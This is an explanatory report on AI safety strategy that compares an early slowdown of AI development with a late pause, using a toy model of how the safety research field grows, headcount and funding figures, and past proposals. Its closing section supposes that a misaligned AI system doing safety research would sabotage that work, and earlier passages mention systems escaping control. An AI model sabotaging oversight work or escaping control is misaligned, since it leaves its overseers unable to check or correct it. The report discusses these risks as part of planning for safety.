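# Early slowdown or late pause: when delaying AI capabilities buys the most safety research

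## The choice between slowing AI early and pausing it late

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems grow more capable every year, and many of the people who build them think a future system could cause a catastrophe unless its developers first learn how to control it. AI safety research is the attempt to learn this. It includes alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend, and methods for testing what a system can do and containing one that misbehaves. More money, people and time would all help this research, and slowing the rest of AI development is one way to get more time.

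Suppose that a society can obtain only one year of delay. It could take the year now, while AI is still well short of the dangerous level, or wait until just before AI gets there. In principle, dangerous systems arrive one year later in both cases. Stopping now would give today's researchers a year to study today's AI systems. Waiting would provide far stronger systems to study and perhaps many more researchers, but it would leave little room for error if the stop came a few months late. People who agree on most other things in AI safety disagree about which year is worth more, and about whether a society that planned to wait would in fact stop.

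### The deadline picture

Most of the arguments rest on a simple picture of safety research as work against a deadline. Each year, researchers build on earlier findings while AI capabilities grow. At some point the best systems become able to do catastrophic damage if nobody has solved the problems of controlling them. Developers can continue safely only if the research completed by then covers the problems they face.

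Writers on this subject use some terms loosely, so this report defines them here. The *threshold* is the level of AI capability at which a system with unsolved safety problems could cause a catastrophe. Faster or slower progress changes when AI reaches the threshold, but not the threshold itself. *Delay* is how much later AI reaches the threshold because of something such as a law, a chip shortage or a company's change of mind. An *early slowdown* is a delay while AI is well short of the threshold, and a *late pause* is a delay when AI is just short of it. *Crunch time* is the period shortly before developers build or deploy systems at the threshold.

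A pause can delay the threshold by less than its own length. If companies stop their largest training runs for six months but keep buying chips and collecting ideas, they may make up part of the lost ground afterwards and might reach the threshold only three or four months later than they would have without the pause. Stein-Perlman likewise writes in *Slowing AI*, a series of short posts, that it is not obvious how much a compulsory pause on large training runs slows dangerous AI.

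A *researcher-year*, meaning one person working full time on safety for one year, is a useful unit for comparing the research done in different years. Two hundred people working for eighteen months put in 300 researcher-years. The unit measures effort rather than results, so a year spent on a kind of system that nobody ends up building counts as much as a year that solves a central problem. This matters because one argument for waiting is that researchers near the threshold would know better what to work on.

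Nobody knows how many researcher-years would be enough. *We're Not Ready* (2023), an essay on pausing and on companies' own safety policies, lists information security and breakthroughs in alignment among the things the world would need. According to the essay, information security could take years to build up, nobody can put a timetable on the breakthroughs, and even decades might or might not be enough. A single year of delay therefore cannot be relied on to produce enough research, but it can raise the chance that the research is sufficient when the threshold arrives. Comparing an early year with a late one means comparing how much each raises that chance.

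The picture also leaves out uses of extra time besides technical research. Stein-Perlman noted that governments can respond, people in the companies can come to a truer view of the risk, and advocates can recruit. Developers can also use the time to make a particular system safe, which takes money, time or performance (the *alignment tax*). They can do this only once the system exists, so extra time today doesn't directly help with it. Overall, Stein-Perlman judged that, roughly speaking, time during crunch time is more valuable than time before it, but warned that the size of the difference is unclear even for a single goal.

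### Halts, slower progress and who takes part

A year of delay can come from a halt or from a slower pace. Stopping all progress for twelve months delays reaching the threshold by a year. Running at half speed for two years has the same effect, because only one year's worth of progress happens in that time. An early slowdown can take either form, but a late pause has to be close to a halt, because so little progress remains before the threshold that merely slowing it would add little delay.

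In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, used a broader notion of slowing than either of these. It included slower AI progress in general, as when funding falls; a shift of effort from riskier projects to others; and a halt to some category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. Such a halt has no fixed length, and for some systems it might never end. A society that adopted this rule would no longer be deciding when to use a single year of delay, but it would still have to decide at what level of capability the rule begins to apply.

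Who stops matters just as much. If one developer pauses alone, its competitors carry on, so the pause can delay the threshold by no more than its lead over the next developer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). On those figures, no single company could delay the threshold by a year by pausing alone. Anthropic had drawn a similar conclusion in June, in a report on AI systems that help to build their successors. According to Fudan University's summary, the company held that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a verified joint pause by well-resourced laboratories in several countries.

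A pause can last longer than the leader's lead over its rivals if it actually binds all the leading developers and nobody outside it is close behind. The design of the rule still matters. Stein-Perlman's example was a temporary ban on training runs above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the arithmetic that goes into training a model. Such a ban holds back the developers at the front while the others catch up, so when it ends the front-runners have a smaller lead and less time for caution. A rise in the price of computing power would slow everybody about equally.

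People often confuse a pause by a single company with one under an international agreement. A company with a few months' lead can sensibly reason that it can pause for only a few months and should save them for later. It is much less clear that this reasoning applies to an international agreement, whose length depends on politics and on how well the parties can check on one another.

### How the question arose

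In her December 2022 essay, Grace complained that people who worried about extinction from AI had hardly considered slowing it down. She had spent months collecting their reasons. Three came from a post by the blogger Scott Alexander: slowing down would let less careful countries and companies win the race, worldwide coordination looked hopeless, and campaigning for it would antagonise AI researchers whose goodwill was useful. She also listed other opinions she had heard. Some people thought that slowing AI was futile and would only postpone extinction by a few years. Others doubted that regulators could understand the technology, or expected advanced AI to lower other risks enough to offset its own.

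The fourth entry on her list was that fast progress might be better for safety, for several possible reasons. Speeding up capabilities work now might make progress smoother, or force it to be slower later. Safety work is also perhaps best done just before the risky system is built, in which case the best plan might be to "get as close to dangerous AI as possible and then stop". This is the simplest version of the late pause. She added a weaker claim that if safety work done far ahead of time is nearly useless, an early delay would do no harm but would gain little.

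Grace reported this opinion without endorsing it. She gave no names or numbers, so her list is evidence that the idea was circulating by 2022, but little evidence of how many people held it. She remarked that people around her were already thinking about how to coordinate a slowdown later, for instance when a company was about to deploy a dangerous system, but she found no serious thought about slowing AI immediately. Her own tentative view was that the first-pass answer to whether anyone should try should be a strong "probably".

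Three months later, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute campaigned for the early option with an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. More than 31,000 people signed the letter.

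The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a narrower pause than much of the reaction to it suggested. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause would affect a very small number of developers and could be defined by a limit on the computation used in a training run. AI research in general would continue, and products already on sale could stay on the market. As a precedent, the institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming the research.

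OpenAI had written that it might "at some point" become important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of the computation used to create them. The signatories agreed, and added, "That point is now." They argued that developers were racing to build systems they could not understand or control, and that nobody was planning for the consequences carefully enough. They did not claim that six months in 2023 would yield more safety research than six months later on. The institute also conceded that the measures it wanted would take longer than six months, and hoped that the pause would build the political will for them. It said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That assurance looks less reliable given the leads that Amodei described in 2026, if any serious competitor stayed outside the pause.

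The leading developers did not stop. Systems more powerful than GPT-4 followed without the catastrophe that defines the threshold. In this report's terms, the letter was therefore a call for an early slowdown, regardless of how close its signatories thought the danger was.

In 2026, AI companies and their employees reopened the question. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to support an international means of slowing AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their own training. Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment in slowing down, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable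 successors.

### Three positions

By then the argument had moved from whether to slow AI towards when to do it. In *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (2026), Grace says she often hears the reply that a pause would be right at some point, but not yet. There are three main positions on timing.

- Save the delay for the end: let AI develop until it is just short of the threshold and stop there, when researchers have the strongest systems to study and the clearest view of the problem.
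- Slow down early: begin while AI is still well short of the threshold, because stopping takes time and nobody can be sure where the threshold lies.
- Build the means to stop now and slow by stages: set up the laws, monitoring and agreements that a halt would need, and reduce the pace step by step as AI becomes more capable.

One point of disagreement between supporters of an early slowdown and supporters of a late pause is whether anyone would recognise the threshold for pausing and stop in time. A late pause has no value if developers pass the threshold without noticing, or notice but cannot agree to stop, however much safety research the pause would have allowed.

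The other question is whether an early pause makes a later one harder or easier. It might use up a developer's lead and the public's patience, or it might create institutions and experience that make the next pause easier to arrange. In the second case, the society imagined at the start could pause for a year now and still pause for another year at the end.

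## How growth in the safety field changes what a year of delay buys

If any pause goes exactly as planned, early or late, and nobody misses the threshold, the value of a year of delay depends on how much safety research people do because of it. The field is growing, so a later year should come with more researchers. Whether a society should therefore save its delay for later depends on why the field is growing.

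### The arithmetic of buying time

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that many alignment researchers should give up research and work on "buying time" instead. This included designing tests that would lead a company to hold back a dangerous system, writing papers that turn abstract worries about AI into experiments, and doing outreach to AI companies. They guessed that roughly 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment and thought the share should be about 50%. One of their main reasons was that a researcher who delays AI by a year gives everyone in the field another year to work, while a year spent on research adds only one person's work. They roughly estimated that each hour spent on buying time would gain 1.5 to 5 hours of research, though they were already revising that estimate.

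Akash Wasil posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, as *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022). A commenter there called Emrik reduced the multiplier to a product:

research done = number of workers × rate of work × time

Raising any of the three by 1% raises the total by 1%. If there are 300 alignment researchers, an average one supplies about 0.3% of the research. Someone who gives up a year of research therefore breaks even by delaying AI by 0.3% of a year, or a little over a day. With 600 researchers, about 15 hours would be enough.

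Another commenter, Linch, was not persuaded. He compared the 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 30,000 people trying to advance AI capabilities, and concluded that someone would have to be about a hundred times better at buying time than at research for the switch to be worthwhile. Emrik replied that the number of people on the other side affects both activities equally and so cancels out. Linch answered that slowing AI runs directly against the interests of the people building it, whereas they might gladly adopt an inexpensive safety technique. He seems right that the opposition doesn't simply cancel. But his point is about how hard a year of delay is to obtain, not its value once obtained, which is what Emrik's product estimates.

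The product also treats the number of workers as fixed. Emrik noted that growth in the field would strengthen the case for buying time, since more people would be working during the added time. This supports delay in general but doesn't yet show that the delay should come late.

### Which year is the extra one?

Larsen and colleagues did prefer late delay, which they called "end time". Their example was a test that reveals misbehaviour in a system just before a company deploys it, so that the company slows down and warns the others. They gave six reasons for valuing time gained in this way:

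- The whole field gets it.
- The field is then at its largest.
- Researchers understand the problem better.
- Research that has to proceed in sequence gets longer to do so.
- AI systems may be able to help with the research.
- Researchers know what kind of system they have to make safe.

A general slowing of AI progress, they wrote, keeps the first four advantages and loses the last two.

It seems odd at first that the second advantage survives, because a society that slows AI now, while the field is small, still gets the benefit of the field being large at the end. A commenter called jskatt raised a similar question, asking Akash and his co-authors what it means to say that the extra time comes "later" if an action simply makes the total time longer.

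A society that is five years from the threshold and pauses for one year will have six years instead of five. They are the same six calendar years whether it pauses in the first or the last, so the year it gains is always the sixth. The timing of the pause determines the capability level at which AI stands still for twelve months, which is roughly today's level for an early pause and just below the threshold for a late one. "Later" can therefore only mean "at a higher level of capability".

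So whatever in safety research depends only on the date is the same under either plan, and only what depends on the state of AI can differ. The field's growth therefore divides into *calendar-driven growth*, which continues over time even if AI capability stands still, and *capability-driven growth*, which happens only because AI systems become more capable.

Training programmes that produce a new class every year are an example of calendar-driven growth. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* describes another example, the compounding that occurs as money earns stock market returns and researchers mentor new researchers. Growth is capability-driven when a graduate student takes up safety after seeing what a new model can do, or when a company uses revenue from a better product to hire safety staff.

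A possible third kind of growth comes from past safety research leading to more research. An anonymous commenter raised it under the philosopher Toby Ord's 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project on the timing of work against existential risk. The commenter distinguished safety work that grows with time, with general AI progress, or with the safety work already done, and doubted that the last described AI safety. A year later, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute assumed something like this third kind in one of his models. For the timing of a pause, it belongs with calendar-driven growth, because researchers keep publishing and teaching while AI stands still, and any growth that comes from their work continues too.

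Larsen and colleagues counted a larger safety field as a benefit of any delay because the number of alignment researchers was growing each year. Help from AI systems and knowledge of the final architecture are different because they come only as capabilities advance, so a year at today's level doesn't provide them. This distinction holds if the field grows over time regardless of AI progress. If the field grows because AI advances, an early slowdown loses that benefit too.

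### A model with both kinds of growth

The following model is an illustration made for this report, not a forecast. Write the number of safety researchers as

N = N₀ · e^(at + bc)

Here N₀ is the number today and t is the time in years from now. Capability, c, is measured in years of undelayed progress, so c = 3 means the capability AI would have three years from now if nobody delayed it. Calendar-driven growth has rate a, and capability-driven growth has rate b. The threshold is c = T.

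With no pause, capability and the calendar move together (c = t), and the field grows at the combined rate a + b. The research done before the threshold is the number of researchers added up over T years:

N₀ · (e^((a+b)T) − 1) / (a + b)

Now let AI stand still for D years when it reaches capability s. Up to that point nothing has changed. During the pause, the field starts from N₀ · e^((a+b)s) people and grows at the rate a alone, because b has nothing to act on. Over D years those people do

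N₀ · e^((a+b)s) · (e^(aD) − 1) / a

researcher-years of work. The pause also has an effect after it ends. AI passes through the remaining levels of capability, from s to T, at its old speed, but it reaches each of them D years later than it would have. Calendar-driven growth has continued in the meantime, so at each level there are e^(aD) times as many researchers as there would have been. That adds a further

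N₀ · (e^(aD) − 1) · (e^((a+b)T) − e^((a+b)s)) / (a + b)

researcher-years. Together, the two parts give the research gained from the pause:

gain = N₀ · (e^(aD) − 1) · [ e^((a+b)s) / a + (e^((a+b)T) − e^((a+b)s)) / (a + b) ]

If all growth follows capability (a = 0), the second part disappears and the gain is N₀ · D · e^(bs), which is the size of the field when the pause starts times the length of the pause. This gain rises with s, so the best time to pause is just before the threshold.

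If all growth follows the calendar (b = 0), the two terms containing s cancel and leave

gain = N₀ · e^(aT) · (e^(aD) − 1) / a

The research gained from a delay does not depend on when the pause happens. It is the research that people do between year T and year T + D, the extra year at the end, which a society gets whether it pauses today or later.

For mixtures, the gain rises as the pause moves later whenever b is above zero, and it rises faster when b is larger relative to a. A late pause produces more researcher-years than an early one only to the extent that the field's growth follows capability.

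Neither extreme result requires exponential growth, which only makes the algebra easier. If the number of researchers depends only on the date, a pause at any stage adds the research done between the old threshold date and the new one, whatever the shape of the growth curve. This matters because exponential growth may not last. Ord expected a movement's growth to level off once it had reached the people who were easiest to recruit. A field that levels off in year four still gains equally from an early and a late pause, provided that when it levels off depends only on the date.

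### Six hundred researchers, five years from the threshold

Suppose there are 600 safety researchers today and their number grows by 21% a year, based on the counts in the next section. Suppose also that the threshold is five years away and the pause lasts one year. Without a pause, the field would do about 5,016 researcher-years of work before the threshold. The table shows how many researcher-years the pause would add.

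| What drives the 21% growth | Pause now | Pause after 2.5 years | Pause at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar only | 1,714 | 1,714 | 1,714 |
| Half calendar, half capability | 1,131 | 1,323 | 1,633 |
| Capability only | 600 | 966 | 1,556 |

In the middle row, each kind of growth would by itself enlarge the field by 10% a year, and 1.10 × 1.10 = 1.21.

If the field's growth is calendar-driven, a pause taken now adds 1,714 researcher-years of safety work. The 600 current researchers and their new colleagues do about 661 of these during the pause. The other 1,053 come afterwards, because the field is 21% larger at every later stage of AI than it would have been without the pause. If growth is capability-driven, the pause adds nothing afterwards, because the field stops growing until AI development resumes.

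A late pause adds between 1,556 and 1,714 researcher-years in every row, while the amount an early pause adds varies almost threefold. Uncertainty about what drives the field's growth therefore mostly affects the estimate for an early pause. A late pause adds 2.6 times as much research as an early one if growth depends on capability alone, and about 1.4 times as much in the mixed case. These ratios don't depend on the length of the pause.

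Even the larger ratio is modest compared with some claims in the debate that a late year is worth two or ten times as much as a year now. At 21% growth a year, the field takes 3.6 years to double and about 12 years to become ten times as large. To grow tenfold in five years, it would have to grow by 58% a year, and all of that growth would have to follow capability. Someone who expects the threshold in five years and thinks a late year is worth ten of today's must therefore attribute most of the difference to something other than the number of researchers.

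The middle term of Emrik's product, the rate of work, may be higher near the threshold, either because AI systems help researchers get more done or because the system under study resembles the dangerous one. In a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Ord used "nearsightedness" for the opposite problem, that work done far ahead of a risk is more likely to address the wrong thing. These effects fit the existing formula. Improvements in the rate of work that depend on capability add to b, and those that come only with years of accumulated thought add to a. If better systems alone made each researcher four times as productive over the five years, and growth in the number of researchers also followed capability, a late year would be worth about ten times an early one (2.6 × 4).

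Growth in the field also takes time. A physicist alarmed by a new model this spring may need two years to retrain and find a post. Suppose the size of the field follows capability with a two-year lag. A pause now would then add 878 researcher-years instead of 600, because people already moving into the field would keep arriving while AI stands still. For the same reason, a pause at the threshold would add 1,714. The late pause still adds more, but less than twice as much. Until the lag runs out, capability-driven growth behaves like calendar-driven growth, so the two would be hard to tell apart in a short pause.

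The formula favours an early pause by assuming that stopping AI development leaves the safety workforce as it was. A halt might instead free capability researchers to work on safety. If the safety workforce doubled for the length of the pause, and its growth were otherwise calendar-driven, the doubling would add 661 researcher-years if the pause came now and 1,714 if it came five years from now. Timing would then matter even with b at zero. It would again make no difference if the number of people a halt would free were not growing, for example if 500 people switched over at either date.

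### When more researchers get in each other's way

Counting researcher-years assumes that 1,200 people achieve twice as much in a year as 600. They probably don't. Some will duplicate each other's work, the easiest problems will go first, and coordination takes time. (Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones, which is a separate argument for starting early.)

A standard way to allow for crowding is to make yearly research output proportional to N raised to a power below 1. At a power of one half, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 41%. In the model, this multiplies both a and b by the chosen power. A field whose numbers grow by 21% a year then increases its output by only 10% a year, so growth in numbers would take 24 years instead of 12 to make a year ten times as valuable. The advantage of the late pause falls from 2.6 times to 1.6 when capability alone drives growth,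 and from 1.4 times to 1.2 in the mixed case. Timing still makes no difference when all growth follows the calendar.

Nobody has measured the right exponent well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), an economic model of how a regulator might slow a leading AI developer, makes a comparable assumption about computing power. There, the developer normally gives safety research 5% of its computing power. Half of what it learns needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Moving every chip to safety therefore multiplies the share by 20 but the speed of learning by only 2.74. Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and an exponent of one half is likewise a guess, but the example shows how quickly crowding can shrink the benefit of a large late effort.

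### When each extra bit of research matters less

The value of 600 more researcher-years may also depend on how many the field has already done. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that when people have very little idea how difficult a problem is, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources they put in. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 then helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so the value of a pause depends on the percentage by which it increases the total.

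If the field has always grown by 21% a year, its past work comes to about 3,148 researcher-years, and the total would reach 8,164 by the threshold in year five. The calendar-driven gain of 1,714 is 21% of that total. The percentage is the same whether the threshold is two years away or twenty, because the gain and the total grow with T at the same rate. Cotton-Barratt similarly found that if work on a problem grows exponentially and returns are logarithmic, the expected benefit of a boost to research funding or effort doesn't depend on when people need the solution.

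If growth is driven by capabilities instead, a pause at the threshold adds 19% to the total researcher-years, however far away the threshold is. A pause now adds 7% if the threshold is five years away but less than 3% if it is ten years away, because the same 600 researcher-years are a smaller share of a much larger total. In the mixed case with five years to go, a pause now adds 14% and one at the threshold adds 20%.

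None of this changes which of the two plans is better. Both add to the same total by the same threshold, so the plan that adds more researcher-years also raises the chance of success more, however steeply returns fall off. But proportional returns do change how important it is to know how far away the threshold is. A society deciding whether to pause today could ignore that question if growth were calendar-driven, at least as far as the amount of research is concerned, but with capability-driven growth an early pause loses most of its value if the threshold turns out to be distant.

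The assumption of steady past growth also matters here. If most of the old research was about kinds of AI that nobody builds any more, the useful total is smaller than 3,148, so any extra year adds a larger percentage to it.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Slowing AI capabilities progress to half speed for two years delays it by one year, as a twelve-month halt would, but spreads the extra time over a range of capability levels instead of adding it all at a single level.

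The research gained from a year of delay is the extra time spent at each level of capability multiplied by the research output at that level, summed over all levels. If the safety field's growth depends only on AI capability, running at half speed from today adds 661 researcher-years, slightly more than the 600 from a halt today, because AI and the field both keep growing during the slowdown. Running at half speed over the last year's worth of progress before the threshold adds 1,417, compared with 1,556 for a halt at the very end. Spreading the delay evenly, so that every year's worth of progress takes 1.2 years, adds 1,003.

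If growth is calendar-driven, all of these schedules add 1,714. If it is half calendar-driven, the evenly spread slowdown adds 1,347, a little more than a one-year halt in the middle of the period. The amount of research therefore depends much less on whether AI development halts or slows than on how capable AI is when the extra time comes. A slowdown that becomes stronger as AI advances gets most of the advantage of a late pause without depending on a single well-timed stop.

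Gan applies the same accounting to risk. In that model, one part of the risk builds up with each month that a system of a given capability is in use. The other part comes from each step to a stronger system, however quickly developers take it. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper (Gan, 2026), explains that slowing down lets developers reach each level with more safety knowledge but also means they spend more months there. The researcher-year count includes the added knowledge but not the risk from those extra months.

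### Danger on the way to the threshold

Leaving out the danger is harmless in the deadline picture, where research counts the same whether it is finished five years or five days before the threshold. If the danger builds up gradually, research finished late can't reduce the risks that came before it.

Growth in the safety field considerably changes the value of waiting in Gan's scenario. The scenario runs for 18 months, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that surpasses top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, it carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate. A month of safety research at the usual effort removes 8.3% of all later risk.

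Gan then inserts a 12-month pause at different points and moves the computing power from capability research to safety research. If safety research is equally productive throughout, and what researchers learn early stays useful, pausing at the very start works best, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. At the usual level of safety effort, an extra month of delay after month 15.9 adds more risk than it removes, because the system in use is already dangerous and little of the danger is still to come.

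More surprisingly, the best time to pause stays at the start even if growing capability makes safety research three times as productive by the end. In the researcher-year count, an improvement that large would clearly favour waiting. The difference is probably partly because capability in the scenario takes about 15 months to get halfway and only three to cover the other half, so most of the improvement in research arrives together with most of the danger.

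In Gan's calculations, waiting to start the pause helps noticeably only when productivity grows and early knowledge also goes out of date. If half of that knowledge is lost over the 18 months but productivity stays constant, the best starting date moves to month 2.1, for a negligible gain of 0.03 percentage points. If productivity also triples, the best date is month 9.2, and the chance of catastrophe is 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

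These results suggest that a pause "just before the threshold" should begin before the risk starts to climb steeply, even if that makes research somewhat less productive. They don't show that a pause today would be better than a pause just before the danger, because Gan's timeline starts when AI can already automate software engineering. Even the earliest pause in the comparison therefore falls near the end of the period covered by the five-year example. The results also give another reason, besides the growth of the field, to ask whether research done on today's systems will still be useful for the dangerous ones.

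## How fast safety research capacity is growing, and why

The 600 researchers and the 21% growth rate in the five-year example come from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. It estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Papers and funding have grown much faster than this headcount. It is harder to say how much of the growth would continue if AI stopped advancing, and the answer changes again once AI systems do part of the research.

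### How many people work on safety

McAleese listed every technical safety organisation he could find, 70 in all, and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. He called the final numbers intuitive guesses. Three of the organisations have closed, and the other 67 have an estimated 604 staff in total. He fitted exponential curves to the data for 2010 to 2025 and found that the number of organisations grew by 24% a year and the number of staff by 21%. For the 49 non-technical organisations, he found that a straight line fits well and also gave a growth rate of about 30% a year, although linear growth has no constant percentage rate.

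McAleese had no record of past staff numbers, so his curve assumes that each organisation had its 2025 staff from the day it opened. Google DeepMind, with 30 safety staff, therefore counts as 30 people in 2010. One reader who remembered 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worked on catastrophic risk from AI that year. The model has about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high. Overcounting the early years makes growth look slower than it was.

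Because of that assumption, the curve mostly shows when today's organisations were founded. Adding up the table by founding date gives 134 technical staff at the end of 2019, 522 at the end of 2023 and 604 in September 2025. The total grew 40% a year for four years, then less than 10% a year. The slowdown may not be real, since new organisations start small and the method misses recent growth at older ones.

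The growth rate also depends on the 2022 baseline. In 2022, McAleese estimated that there were 300 technical staff, and growth from 300 to 604 in three years is 26% a year. His new table implies 386 for 2022, which lowers the rate to 16%. The earlier estimate was lower partly because he knew of fewer organisations, and partly because he assumed that each one began with a single person and added staff steadily. Another reader noticed that his revisions to past years always go up, as if he keeps discovering people who had already worked on safety for years. If that pattern holds, the true number today could be 50% to 100% higher than his estimate.

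The count also misses people who work on safety outside self-described safety organisations, especially in universities and in China. Its figures for the organisations it does include can be well off. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where a member of the centre would have said 18. On the non-technical side, it lists 25 at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, though someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

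The counts differ most for the large AI companies. McAleese's table has 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. Six months later, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that four laboratories had 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of their employees, with about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. OpenAI's safety staff are unlikely to have grown from 15 to 200 in half a year. McAleese tried to count only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and Olson probably used a wider definition. Without a shared definition, the two counts can't show whether the companies' safety staff are growing.

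### Papers and money

Counting papers captures the work of many people McAleese missed. A 2026 project used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). Using titles and abstracts, the model sorted the papers into AI safety and neighbouring classes such as fairness, truthfulness and general capabilities. It put 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, under safety.

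| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

The yearly number of safety papers rose 111-fold, though from a tiny base. This is partly because the conferences now accept more than four times as many papers as in 2019, but the share on safety also rose about 25-fold. Most of the newcomers work outside the organisations McAleese counted. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

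It is uncertain how much of this work bears on the threshold. The model was given only abstracts, the boundary between safety and related fields is unclear, and the project did not score papers for their relevance to catastrophe. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers. AI control, which means getting useful work safely out of a system that may be hostile, has only nine papers in eight years, although much of this research appears only as preprints or blog posts.

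Funding has also outpaced headcount. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is the field's largest funder. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will likely commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

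The 13 funders covered in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) account for about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, roughly three times as much. These totals are imprecise because some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another, one large foundation has no figure for 2025, and the $250 million entered for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate for a programme that had not published its list of grants by November. The table also omits what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which may be a large part of all safety spending.

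Tripling the money probably won't triple the research in the same year. Many of the new grants cover several years, such as more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. Some of the money will pay for computing power and higher salaries. Good people are also scarce, and Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

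### What drives the growth

If people join the field because AI is advancing, a pause now would slow recruitment. The timing of past growth fits that explanation fairly well. McAleese saw technical work accelerate from around 2020, the year GPT-3 was released, and non-technical work from around 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Of the 604 technical staff in his table, 363 work at organisations that opened between 2021 and 2023. Conference papers rose from 101 to 370 in 2024, their largest proportional jump, and researchers submitted most of the 2024 papers within 18 months of ChatGPT's release.

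Funders' explanations are better evidence than timing because they give a motive. Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking attributes the urgency largely to shorter forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Those forecasts rest on rapid progress in capabilities, AI systems that write code on their own, and AI companies' revenue growth. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends even more directly on AI progress, since it owns a large stake in OpenAI. Progress in capabilities therefore seems to have driven much of the recent funding.

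The same grantmaker's second reason for spending quickly was that organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. If so, some of the growth set off by recent AI progress has yet to happen, and it would happen even if AI stopped advancing now.

A good deal of new research capacity is already funded or in training. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has a grant of $68 million over three years and plans to roughly triple its capacity. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments from 2025 that will let the research organisation expand. According to Manifund, a German investor has promised €50 million over three to seven years. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all that year, and offers up to $200,000 to people moving into safety or biosecurity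 full time. A graduate student two years into a doctorate on interpretability would probably finish it during a pause.

We can't tell from these figures whether the field grew simply with time or in response to AI, because AI capability has risen every year since the counts began and either kind of growth would have left much the same record. Donors also react to what they expect AI to do next. A pause that postponed dangerous AI might make some of them less generous or convince others that the danger was real, but there has been no long pause from which to learn which would happen.

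The evidence points to a mixture, in which AI progress brings in attention and money, and people follow a year or more later. The loss from stopping early for one year would therefore be smaller than the capability-only row of the previous section's table suggests. That reasoning would not apply to a five-year pause, because most of today's grants would run out before it ended.

### AI systems as safety researchers

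AI systems that do safety research would strengthen the link between AI capabilities and safety research capacity. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely increasingly on AI to make later AI safe.

Cotra's account centres on crunch time, when AI systems have begun to automate AI research. By default, nearly all of their labour would go into building stronger systems, and the world might have about 12 months before one of those stronger systems was beyond anyone's control. Cotra wants developers to redirect much of that labour to protective work, including alignment, finding and repairing software vulnerabilities before attackers can use them, defences against engineered diseases, and tools to help people reason and negotiate better.

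The plan depends on a window in which AI is useful enough to change safety research but still controllable. People would have to see the window coming, and it would have to last about six months to a year even without a slowdown. If AI went from modest to vastly superhuman abilities in days or weeks, there would be no time to redirect anything. The plan could also fail if AI became brilliant at AI research while staying poor at everything else. A misaligned system would have reason to sabotage any protective work, so developers would need ways to check what it produced.

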